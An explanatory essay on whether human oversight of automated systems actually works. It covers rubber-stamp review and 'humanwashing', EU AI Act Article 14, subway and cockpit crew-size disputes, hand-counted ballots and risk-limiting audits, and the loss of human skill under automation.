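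Giving a person control without the information to use it well can be more dangerous than having no person involved. At Three Mile Island, the operators made the accident much worse because the designers had let them overrule the safety system without giving them that information. News reports blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". But managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that set off the accident, and they had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

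The term fits best when the person could have done little to prevent the harm, so the safety driver in Uber's fatal Arizona crash is a less clear example. Prosecutors charged the driver and declined to charge Uber. But the driver was watching television, had a working brake, and deserved some of the blame.

Unfair blame harms the operator and can make the next accident more likely, because a company that can blame a crash on an inattentive driver has less reason to redesign the car.

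### Can a weak check be worse than none?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and finds two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can answer concerns about a system's errors by promising that a person will review its decisions. If the system then harms someone, the agency can blame front-line staff.

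Some rules also give organisations a reason to add a person who does nothing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that certain protections in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that adds a human signature may avoid them. They call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when talk of a "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without showing what the human achieves. Spatola (2026), writing about American policy in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government.

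A weak check may still be better than none. Michigan's investigators failed to correct thousands of false accusations, but few claimants would have preferred to have the computer decide alone. Green also acknowledges that people sometimes help, as when child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and does not propose simply removing the human reviewers.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what would have happened without the check. Suppose that software wrongly accuses 100 people a year and a hurried clerk saves 20 of them. If the office would have used the software anyway, the clerk does 20 people a real service. But if the legislature allowed the software only because a clerk would review each case, then without that promise nobody would have received a false accusation from it. The promise of review has harmed 80 people. (This ignores any mistakes the office would have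 made without the software, which could change the answer.)

Where a system is already in use and nobody will withdraw it, removing a poor human check makes things worse. Before an agency adopts a system, however, officials should not count a human check in its favour without evidence that the check works. Green's proposal would likewise require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and would let the public review both before the system starts.

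### How European law looks for a real reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets out what a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
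- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

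Article 14 addresses several causes of symbolic oversight, but it mostly concerns what the overseer can do. It doesn't set a minimum review time per case or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Wilson and colleagues point out that the legal meaning of effective oversight is still unclear. An office whose trained clerks have a working override but must review 400 files a day might still argue that it complies.

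In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA and the bank could have divided the work so that neither was responsible for an automated decision.

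The ruling makes it harder to avoid the GDPR's rules by putting a person at the end of the process, but it doesn't settle how heavily a lender must rely on a score before those rules apply. When they do apply, the main remedy is more human review. People are generally entitled to human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, but the new reviewer could be as hurried as the last.

### Tests an outsider can apply

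Auditors, journalists and courts often look first at the *override rate*. A low rate proves nothing on its own because, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out, the model may be good or the review may be a formality.

The two imaginary reviewers from the discussion of error-catching show how misleading the override rate can be. The attentive one stops about half of a machine's errors, and the hurried one stops 6%. If the attentive reviewer checks a machine that makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the hurried one checks a machine that makes 80, each overrules about 5 decisions, assuming they overrule only errors. Both then have an override rate of 0.5%, but the attentive reviewer lets through 5 errors and the hurried one lets through 75.

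To tell the two apart, an auditor needs an independent estimate of how often the machine is wrong. Experts can provide one by deciding a random sample of cases again without seeing the machine's answers. A high override rate needs the same comparison, since a reviewer may be overruling correct decisions. Auditors should also look for changes made before the machine gives its recommendation, as when the Polish clerks changed the questionnaire answers.

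*Time per case* can show that a review was inadequate, but not that it was good. If reading a file takes at least five minutes and half the approvals take under 40 seconds, reviewers can't have read the files in those cases. A long review is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have left the file open during lunch. The median is more useful than the average, since a few very long reviews can raise the average enough to hide hundreds of short ones. Recording whether the reviewer opened the underlying evidence also helps.

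Even a small test with planted errors can expose a very poor check. If reviewers miss all 50 planted errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they catch fewer than about 6% of such errors. The planted errors should include the most harmful kind. For example, adding a few women to a list of male targets would test only the part of the review that the Israeli officers said they were already doing.

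An auditor can also check whether refusals are upheld by picking cases in which a reviewer refused and following them to the end. A manager may have reversed the refusal the next day, or the office may have stopped the payment anyway. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend checking afterwards whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. The most informative cases are those in which the refusal was expensive or annoyed someone senior, because an institution can easily tolerate refusals that do neither. If no reviewer has ever refused anything, the office can run a drill in which a reviewer refuses and see whether the process stops.

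Outsiders can apply these tests only if they can get the records. Poland's labour ministry refused to release its profiling formula, saying the unemployed would use it to cheat. The Panoptykon Foundation obtained the formula only after an administrative court ruled that it was public information.

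## Staffing rules defended as safety measures

Some rules require a second or third person on a train or in a cockpit. Unions and lawmakers usually defend these rules as safety measures, but the rules also protect jobs. An auditor can test a reviewer by planting errors, but that test doesn't suit a subway conductor, who opens and closes the doors and may wait years for the emergency that is supposed to justify the job. To judge the safety argument, it helps to ask what the extra person can do that nothing else on board can, and whether accidents became more common where the job disappeared.

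### New York's subway conductors

Most New York subway trains carry an operator, who drives, and a conductor, who works the doors. The arrangement began as a way to save labour. According to the Effective Transit Alliance's *Impeding Progress, Costing Riders*, early trains needed a worker at the end of each car to open the doors by hand, until new controls in the 1920s let one conductor open them all. Many other cities later had the driver work the doors as well. Reinvent Albany's *Please veto A4873/S4091, prohibiting MTA use of one-person train operation* (2025), a letter from four civic groups to the governor, dates this change to 1968 in Paris, 1998 in Chicago and 2000 in London.

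In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill requiring a conductor on every subway train of more than two cars. Only two legislators voted against it, according to the Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December.

The main safety argument was about emergencies. In New York State's *Senate Bill S4091* (2025), lawmakers argued that passengers need a trained employee besides the driver when something goes wrong in a tunnel or on a bridge. They also described conductors as first responders in a terrorist attack. They put the average rush-hour load at over 10,000 passengers per train, but the Effective Transit Alliance, which campaigns for better transit, calculates that the largest trains hold at most 2,436. Even 2,436 passengers would be a lot for one employee to lead out of a smoky tunnel, especially if that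 employee were hurt.

The Alliance replies that conductors now work in closed cabs and that passengers on new trains can reach the operator with a call button. This is a good reply to concerns about everyday crime, because a conductor whom passengers rarely meet probably deters little of it. The reply is weaker on evacuation, because the conductor would then come out of the cab.

On an ordinary day, the conductor's safety task is to make sure the doors don't trap anyone. An operator at the front of a long train can't see every door, especially on a curved platform, but cameras can help. In 2005 the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, tried one-person trains on the L line, with platform cameras and screens for the operator. The MTA went back to two-person crews after the union objected.

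Conductors don't prevent every door accident. *The $442 Million Question*, an opinion piece from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, points out that in 2022 a Q train with two crew members dragged a passenger to his death after the doors caught his clothing. That accident doesn't show how many deaths conductors have prevented.

Trains on the L and 7 lines already drive themselves. Nessen (2026), in *MTA should eliminate some jobs to prepare for budget woes, watchdog writes*, reports that the operator has few duties, including pressing a button every 20 seconds to signal alertness. Pressing the button shows that the operator is awake but gives them nothing useful to do. The Citizens Budget Commission, a watchdog group, suggests cutting the operator's job on those lines. The conductor, whose job the 2025 bill was meant to protect, may therefore be more useful than the operator.

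### Why the cost is both $10 million and $442 million

People on both sides of the debate quoted very different costs because they were measuring different things. The Citizens Budget Commission (2021) produced the best-known estimate of what the MTA could save and has since published a higher one.

| Amount per year | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Cost of putting conductors back on trains that now run without them | Reinvent Albany |
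| $36.5 million | Saving from cutting operators' jobs on the L and 7 lines | Nessen |
| $442 million | Saving from one-person crews on the whole subway (2021 estimate) | Reinvent Albany |
| $500 million | Saving from one-person crews on the whole subway (2026 estimate) | Nessen |

The MTA runs some trains with only an operator, mainly on shuttles and on a few other lines at night or on weekends. The 2025 bill would have ended this, and Hochul cited the added cost of $10 million a year when she vetoed it, according to Progressive Railroading's *Hochul vetoes two-person crew mandate for NYC subway trains* (2025).

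The MTA could save the $442 million by ending two-person crews. The bill would have prevented those savings rather than added $442 million to the budget. The veto alone doesn't produce them, because the union's contract still requires two people on most trains. Even with the union's agreement, the savings would come gradually as conductors retire or move to other jobs, according to the Marron Institute's *Transit Costs Project Questions Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways*.

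American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety spending. By that measure, two-person crews would have to prevent about 34 deaths a year to be worth $442 million on safety grounds alone, or somewhat fewer if they also prevent injuries. The Manhattan Institute counts more than 409 suicides on the subway between 2008 and 2021, or about 29 a year, and a conductor in a cab could prevent few of those. The institute suggests spending the money on platform doors instead. Annual deaths on Seoul's subway fell from 70 in 2003 to 2 in 2010 after the city installed platform doors.

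### What happened after the veto

In response to the veto, John Chiarello, president of the union's Local 100, pointed out that the contract "prohibits the further unilateral expansion" of one-person trains, according to The Center Square's *Hochul rejects union-backed $10M bill requiring two-person subway crews*. The MTA would therefore have to bargain for any change. It had an opportunity to do so when the contract expired on 15 May 2026, as the World Socialist Web Site's *This should never have happened* (2026) reports.

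The talks stalled over other matters. The MTA initially asked workers to raise their healthcare contributions from 2% to 12%, according to The Chief's *TWU leader threatens to block transit worker contract over concessions* (2026). A later tentative deal dropped that increase but toughened penalties for chronic absenteeism. On 20 November the union's executive committee rejected the deal, mainly because of those penalties, according to The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026). Under New York law, the terms of an expired public-sector contract generally stay in force until there is a new one, so the stalemate kept conductors on the trains.

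Legislators tried again with the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9586A* (2026), which passed both houses and requires a conductor except where one-person trains are already allowed and in use. This exception answers the $10 million objection, because the MTA would not have to put conductors back on any train. But the MTA couldn't extend one-person crews to other lines. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026) warns that this restriction could waste much of the $10.4 billion set aside for modern signals in two five-year spending programmes. Like its predecessor, the bill must go to the governor before it can become law.

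A law would also be harder to undo than a contract. If the union and the MTA later wanted to trade conductors' jobs for higher pay, they could rewrite a contract themselves, but they would need the legislature to change a law.

### What other railways can show

New York University's Marron Institute examined more than 400 subway and commuter rail lines in 36 cities and found two-person crews on fewer than 6.25% of them. This is good evidence that a big city can run a busy railway without conductors. But the figure doesn't measure accidents, so one-person trains could be common and still be slightly more dangerous.

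The Manhattan Institute says that the last death in London related to a train operator was in 1975. That year a train failed to stop at Moorgate station and hit the end of a tunnel, killing 43 people. A guard on board could have applied the emergency brake but had left the controls. London then installed equipment to stop trains from entering dead-end stations too fast, which protected passengers whether or not a guard was paying attention.

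New York's own record is harder to interpret. The Effective Transit Alliance's *An Open Letter Opposing the Renewed Legislative Push on Subway Staffing* (2026) states that the MTA has run one-person trains safely since 1996. But John Samuelsen, a leader of the transport workers' union, objected in 2012 that those trains had only four cars, according to Second Avenue Sagas' *Amidst private negotiations a public statement on OPTO* (2012). A safe record on quiet shuttles is weak evidence that one person can safely run a full-length train at rush hour.

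This problem is likely to arise wherever a railway changes gradually. In *Conversion to One-Person Operation of Heavy-Rail Rapid-Transit Trains*, Battelle Memorial Institute expected railways to start with the most suitable services, such as new lines and off-peak trains. That is a sensible way to reduce risk, but it means the first results will probably look better than later ones.

### Why accident records rarely settle the argument

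Even a perfect safety record can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose one-person services make up 2% of New York's subway trains and in 28 years have had no fatal accident that a conductor could have prevented. By the rule of three, the MTA could be 95% confident that such accidents happen on them less often than about once every nine years. But the whole subway runs 50 times as many trains, so the same rate per train could mean about five fatal accidents a year if the MTA removed every conductor.

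Comparing accidents before and after a change is also difficult. Suppose the subway has one preventable fatal accident a year with conductors, and would have 1.5 without them. Over ten years with conductors and ten without, the expected totals would be 10 and 15. The standard deviation of the difference is √(10 + 15) = 5, so a gap of 5 could easily be due to chance. The expected gap would reach two standard deviations, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, only after 40 years with conductors and 40 without. By then the trains, signals and stations would also have changed.

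Neither the union nor a budget watchdog can therefore treat the lack of proof as evidence for its own view of whether conductors save lives. Samuelsen told the *New York Times*, as quoted by the Manhattan Institute, "It doesn't really matter to us what the data shows". The MTA could still collect better data. It could compare how often doors catch bags and coats, which happens much more often than a death, on trains that rely on cameras and trains that have conductors. It could also time evacuation drills with one crew member and with two.

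### Firemen and freight crews

American railroads had a similar dispute over firemen. On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the fire and kept up the boiler pressure. Diesel locomotives have no fire to tend, but in 1937 the railroads agreed to keep firemen on most of them. Unions argued that the fireman was a second lookout and could stop the train if the engineer collapsed.

In 1962 a presidential commission concluded that diesel locomotives in freight and yard service didn't need firemen. Talks failed, and in August 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national strike. The arbitrators let railroads eliminate up to 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, but mostly protected firemen with long service.

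Train accidents rose sharply later in the 1960s, but cutting firemen may not have been the cause. Railroads were also neglecting their tracks, and inflation pushed more minor accidents above the damage threshold for reporting. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld Arkansas laws that still required full crews. It found the safety evidence conflicting and left the decision to the legislature. In 1972 the railroads and the union agreed to phase out most of the remaining firemen's jobs.

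Later the argument moved to the conductor, the only person besides the engineer on most American freight trains. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person rule while admitting that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. In 2019, under a new president, it withdrew the proposal, partly for lack of evidence. In April 2024, under another president, it issued a two-person rule with some exceptions, and railroads challenged the rule in court. The agency reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence because it changed its mind about what to do when neither side can prove its case.

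The question of crew size became more urgent in July 2013, when a lone engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, without setting enough handbrakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canada's Transportation Safety Board could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. A colleague might have questioned the number of handbrakes or accepted it.

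### The third seat and the second pilot

Many airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. As automation took over this work, manufacturers designed new airliners for two pilots, and the main American pilots' union objected. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member on the new aircraft. Airlines had flown smaller jets with two pilots for years, so the task force had much more relevant experience than New York has with full-length one-person trains.

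Fatal accident rates fell over the following decades as two-person cockpits became standard. Better aircraft and training probably explain most of the improvement, but removing the flight engineer did no obvious harm.

An extra person has still mattered on some flights. In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused a system on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly. An off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit reportedly helped the crew work out how to switch the system off. The next day, the same aircraft had the same problem with only two pilots in the cockpit, and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

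But several people can make the same mistake together. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet, including a flight engineer, were so busy with a faulty indicator light that they didn't notice the aircraft losing height. It crashed in Florida, killing about 100 people.

The case for keeping a second pilot is stronger, because an aircraft still has to land if one pilot falls ill, and the other can take over. In February 2024 the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. The autopilot kept the aircraft stable for about ten minutes, until the captain got back into the cockpit and took control. A subway train can stop if its operator collapses, and a conductor who isn't trained to drive couldn't take over anyway.

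The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has studied a proposal to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise phase of long flights while the other rests. The study concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Identifying the dangers didn't require decades of accident statistics. They included the flying pilot falling ill unnoticed, the resting pilot taking too long to wake up and take over, and a lone pilot's mistakes going uncaught.

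### Protecting jobs

Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim. Subway conductors took their jobs under terms that the MTA had agreed to, and some would struggle to find other work that paid as well. If the MTA cut their jobs to balance its budget, a few thousand people would be harmed by a change that benefits millions of riders and taxpayers. Nessen reports that Samuelsen made a similar complaint about the latest proposal, calling it a plan to balance the budget "off the backs of working people".

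The Effective Transit Alliance found a warning about "further loss of jobs to NYC" in the justification for the 2025 bill, and concluded that the safety argument was mostly a cover. Lawmakers could sincerely want both jobs and safety, but each aim needs its own defence. Anyone defending the jobs should explain who will pay for them, for how long, and why this is better than helping the workers in another way.

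The MTA could promise current conductors that they won't lose their jobs or pay, which would cost less each year as people retired, or it could retrain them as operators and run more trains. A permanent staffing law also protects jobs for people the MTA hasn't hired yet, who have a much weaker claim to protection. The 1963 arbitrators drew a similar distinction when they protected long-serving firemen but let most of the jobs disappear.

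Presenting job protection as safety can also harm safety elsewhere. Pilots' unions oppose single-pilot airliners partly to protect jobs, but they also have good evidence that the second pilot matters for safety. If the public comes to see every staffing rule as make-work, it may ignore the pilots' unions too.

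## Paper ballots and counts that citizens can check

The best argument for counting votes by hand is that voters can watch people sort the ballots into piles, whereas they can't see a computer add up the votes. People are usually worse at counting than machines, but an election result has to be convincing as well as correct, even to voters who wanted the other side to win and don't trust the officials.

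### What a German citizen must be able to check

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The computers stored the votes only in electronic memory and printed the totals at the end of the day. Officials could compare the number of votes with the number of voters, but nobody could check whether a computer had recorded each vote for the right party. Two citizens challenged the use of the computers.

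Their case led to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009). The judges held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Voters must be able to see for themselves that the machine has recorded their choice correctly, at least as a basis for a later recount. An on-screen confirmation isn't enough, because voters would still have to trust the machine that displays it.

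The government had relied on experts at a federal institute to test sample machines. The interior ministry approved the machines but refused to release the test reports because they contained company secrets. The judges decided that publishing the reports, or even the software's source code, would not have solved the problem, because only specialists could evaluate them and the tests took place long before anyone voted.

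The judges were stricter about computers than about paper because one faulty or altered program could change the votes on every machine that runs it. Changing many votes by tampering with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

The ruling still allows machines that print a paper record for the voter to check, and scanners that count ballots marked by hand. The judges did not accept speed as a reason to give up public checks, since the constitution doesn't require a result on election night and hand counts had usually produced a provisional one within hours. The machines used in 2005 were unconstitutional because voters could not have detected a miscount, but the judges let the election result stand because nothing suggested that one had occurred.

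### Why the Dutch returned to paper

In March 2006, 97.7% of Dutch municipalities used voting machines, according to the Election Process Advisory Commission's *Voting with confidence* (2007), a report for the Dutch government. Later that year, a group called "We don't trust voting computers" took some Nedap machines apart. The group showed that anyone with access to a machine could easily swap its program chips and make it miscount (Jacobs and Pieters, *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, 2009). It also got one to play chess. The group presented its findings on national television seven weeks before a general election.

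The group had also found that radio signals from a machine's display could reveal how someone was voting. The intelligence service discovered that this problem was much worse in touchscreen machines from another manufacturer, Sdu. Three weeks before the election, the responsible minister suspended the Sdu machines, which affected about 10% of voters. The campaigners had initially worried about miscounting, but the first machines were withdrawn because they threatened the secrecy of the ballot.

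The Election Process Advisory Commission preferred paper because people can understand and verify it, though it admitted that hand counting is slow and error-prone. If a candidate wanted a recount, the existing voting machines could only print the same totals again. The commission also explained why people who trust computers with their money might still distrust them with their votes. Online banks identify their customers and keep detailed logs, so a customer can trace a wrong payment. Similar logs in an election would connect people to their votes and end the secret ballot.

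The commission recommended a compromise in which one machine would print the voter's choice, the voter would check the printout and put it in a ballot box, and another machine would count the printouts. Engineers built a printer shielded against radio leaks, but it weighed almost 100 kg. The Dutch government's *Framework for the Development of Specifications for Electronic Voting* (2012) reports expert advice that officials would have to test every printer at least once every two years, and again after every fall or knock. Scanning hand-marked ballots was impractical because Dutch ballots list too many candidates to fit into standard scanners. In 2008 the Netherlands went back to paper ballots counted by hand, partly because the alternatives had failed.

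### How accurate is a hand count?

Researchers can measure the accuracy of an election-night count by comparing it with a later, more careful recount. Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues did this for two statewide recounts in Wisconsin in *Learning from Recounts*, which also reports figures from an earlier study of New Hampshire. In all three comparisons, hand counts had roughly twice the error rate of scanners.

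| Election-night counts | Error rate, counted by hand | Error rate, counted by scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 2011 | 0.28% | 0.15% |
| Wisconsin, 2016 (counties that recounted by hand) | 0.24% | 0.12% |
| New Hampshire, 2000–2004 | 1.98% | 0.95% |

These rates include mistakes in copying and adding up numbers, which Ansolabehere and colleagues think caused most of the differences in Wisconsin. The table therefore compares whole procedures and doesn't isolate how well people and scanners read ballots. The pattern also reversed in Wisconsin counties that used machines for some or all of their 2016 recount, although only 41 places there had counted by hand on election night.

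A smaller comparison favours machines more strongly. The Concord Monitor (2021) looked at a New Hampshire district where a recount changed 27 votes in two towns that counted by hand and 17 in four towns that used machines. The machine-counted towns had more than four times as many votes, so the hand counters' error rate was more than six times as high.

Hand counting takes much longer when the ballot has many contests, as American ballots often do. The Columbian reports that after the 2020 election, hundreds of people in Cobb County, Georgia, spent five days counting a single contest on about 397,000 ballots. A county official estimated that counting every contest would have taken 100 days. When Nye County, Nevada, tried hand counting in 2022, its clerk estimated a first-day error rate of about 25%, according to NTFEC (2023), an American task force on election crises. In 2023, staff in Mohave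 County, Arizona, took three days to count 850 test ballots and made 46 errors. The county estimated that a full hand count would cost about $1.1 million and decided against it.

Dutch voters make only one choice in a parliamentary election, so counting by hand is much more manageable. In 2025 more than 100,000 volunteers worked at some 10,000 polling stations, according to the *Evaluatieadvies Tweede Kamerverkiezing 2025* (2026) by the Kiesraad, the Dutch electoral council. That is about one volunteer for every 100 votes. Replacing the hand count might not be cheap. In 2012 the Dutch government cited a Belgian estimate of €10,000 per polling station for a new electronic voting system, which would come to about €100 million for the Netherlands.

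### Why a less accurate count can be easier to trust

Mistakes by separate groups of people tend to cancel out. Suppose hand counters at each of 1,000 polling stations get the gap between two candidates wrong by 10 votes, in a random direction. The typical error in the national total is about 10 × √1,000, or 316 votes. If a faulty program shifts the gap by 10 votes towards the same candidate at every station, the error is 10,000. A hand count could therefore contain more mistakes than a machine count and still be much less likely to produce the wrong winner.

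Counting paper ballots in public works best when polling stations are small. A careless or dishonest team can then affect only a few votes, and observers can follow the whole count, write down the result and compare it with the published one. When the observers come from rival parties, one side will want to report a pile of misplaced ballots that the other would prefer to ignore. These advantages weaken if a party has nobody to send, or if the count lasts so long that the observers stop paying attention.

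Dutch municipalities also publish each polling station's count online, so a voter who chose an obscure candidate can notice if the station recorded no votes for that person. The Kiesraad's *Data-analyse* (2026) reports that the council sent back 131 such complaints for investigation after the 2025 election, and 111 of them led to corrections. Voters can do this only if municipalities publish in time, and more than a fifth had not published everything six days after the election.

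Many of the mistakes were clerical. According to Aalten municipality, staff at one polling station had entered candidate 25's votes under candidate 50, and a recount gave candidate 25 another 53 votes. Corrections after the council's checks changed candidates' totals by 3,715 votes in all, out of 10.6 million, and nearly always moved votes within the same party. The two leading parties were 29,668 votes apart, DutchNews.nl reports.

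People may not trust a result even when it can be checked. The Kiesraad found that some people took the corrections as evidence that the election was unreliable, although the corrections showed that the checks were working. Geert Wilders, whose party came second, had repeated unverified claims of irregularities right after the vote. In *Dolly Parton's sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote*, Nissenbaum (2026) reports that Americans heard similar claims before the 2026 midterms. Officials found no evidence that the machine had switched the sister's vote.

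### Risk-limiting audits

Officials can check a machine count against the paper ballots without counting them all by hand. In a risk-limiting audit, machines count all the ballots and people then inspect a random sample. They keep adding ballots to the sample until it supports the result strongly enough, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the greatest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result. If the reported winner is wrong, an audit with a 5% limit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count. A 5% limit doesn't mean that the result has a 5% chance of being wrong.

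The most efficient version is a comparison audit, in which people read a paper ballot and compare it with the machine's record of the same ballot. Suppose the machines report that Smith beat Jones by 10% of the ballots cast, but Smith did not win. A misread ballot can change the gap by at most two votes, by taking one from Jones and giving one to Smith, so the machines must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. The chance that 60 randomly chosen ballots would include none of these is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%.

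If the audit finds no errors, the number of ballots it needs is approximately:

n = 2 × 1.039 × ln(1/α) / m

Here α is the risk limit and m is the winner's margin as a share of all ballots. The 2 appears because one ballot can change the gap by two votes, and the 1.039 makes the sample slightly larger so the audit can tolerate an occasional error. At a risk limit of 5%, the audit needs about 62 ballots for a margin of 10% and about 620 for a margin of 1%. The number of ballots cast makes almost no difference, so a city and a whole country would need about the same sample.

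Donald Trump won Wisconsin by 0.76% in 2016. A comparison audit that found no errors would have needed to check about 820 of the nearly 3 million ballots. The recount took two weeks and cost about $2 million. But Ansolabehere and colleagues note that election offices rarely kept the records such an audit needs of how the machine had read each ballot, though newer scanners can do so.

Without those records, people can only check whether the sampled ballots favour the winner, as in an opinion poll. This takes roughly 600 ballots for a 10% margin and 60,000 for a 1% margin. Georgia's 2020 presidential margin was about 0.24%, which would have required a sample of more than a million ballots. The state therefore had every county count all its ballots, which took Cobb County five days for that one contest.

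People also count more accurately when the sample is small. Verified Voting (2023), an American group that promotes secure elections, points out that auditors checking a limited number of ballots have less to count and more time to examine each one than people counting on election night.

### What the audit depends on

The paper must reliably record what voters chose. If a machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, the audit will confirm the error, so ballots marked by hand are safer. Officials must also keep the ballots secure and account for all of them. In November 2026, officials in Latah County, Idaho, found in a review before certification that they had left 2,342 machine-counted ballots out of the published results (Gibbs, 2026, *Idaho election officials find 2,675 ballots left out of results*). They then began a recount that the public could watch. An Ohio county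 left more than 2,500 ballots out of its final tally, and including them changed who won a legislative seat (ABC News, 2026, *Ohio county discovers results from over 2,500 ballots that went uncounted*). An audit that sampled only ballots already in the totals would miss such errors, so officials must first compare the number of ballots with the number of voters.

The sample must be random, and nobody should be able to predict it. Officials can publish the machine results first and then roll dice in public to choose the ballots. If they chose the ballots themselves, they could avoid the places where they expected trouble.

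If the sample fails to support the result, officials must be required to count every ballot. Otherwise they could explain away the sample and declare the same winner.

An audit is harder for citizens to understand than a full hand count. Anyone can watch the dice and read the ballots, but people need some knowledge of probability to see why 62 ballots can be enough. The German judges did not consider whether such an audit meets their standard.

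Most other work lacks at least one of the features that make this check possible. A voter creates the paper record before the machine counts it, whereas a clerk reviewing a fraud accusation may see only what the software put in the file. Two people can usually agree on which box a voter marked, but they can't tell what a police summary left out just by reading it. Computers can check a mathematical proof line by line, though people must still make sure it proves the right thing. The audit also tolerates errors too few to change the winner, while a single error in a medical decision can kill a patient. Officials can redo a count because the ballots are stored, but they can't reverse an action such as an air strike.

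A benefits office could still borrow parts of the method. It could keep claimants' statements separate from the software's conclusions and let a claimants' organization watch the random draw. It could also commit in advance to suspending the software and reopening every case if the sample contained too many false accusations.

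## Keeping human skill as a fallback

A benefits office can suspend faulty software only if somebody can process claims without it. Suppose its ten clerks have spent five years approving the software's decisions. They may no longer remember how to assess a claim, and the newest may never have learned. Even with all ten on staff, the office may lack fallback capacity, which is the ability to carry on by hand when an automated system fails or is switched off.

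### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how operators in industrial plants lose skill when their work is automated. Engineers automate the routine parts of a job and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong, so the operator stops practising. A skilled operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of watching, the skilled operator may perform like a beginner. When a fault occurs, the plant is behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

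Knowledge fades along with manual skill, because people remember best what they use often. Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a machine within seconds can't do that, however skilled they are.

A company may not notice the loss of skill for years, because the first people to supervise a machine used to do the work themselves. Their successors won't have that experience. The people who supervise the most reliable machines may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

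In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but one pilot had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators found that the two pilots at the controls had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

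An employer may also let skills fade deliberately. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model an organization in which staff and an automated checker both look for errors. In their example, the organization catches 99.3% of errors with the best checker and 86.8% with the worst. But with the best checker, it has little reason to pay for staff to practice. When the checker first fails, staff who had worked with the best one catch only 21.5% of errors, while those who had worked with the worst catch 75.0%.

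These figures come from assumed costs, so they illustrate the incentive but don't measure it. In the model, the better checker still lowers the expected total cost of errors and training. Letting skills fade may therefore be sensible if the organization can tolerate some missed errors during a failure, but it is a bad idea if one missed error could be a disaster.

### Did AI make Polish doctors worse?

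Much of the debate about deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, concerns colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others.

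The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 that doctors did without AI in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their careers. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

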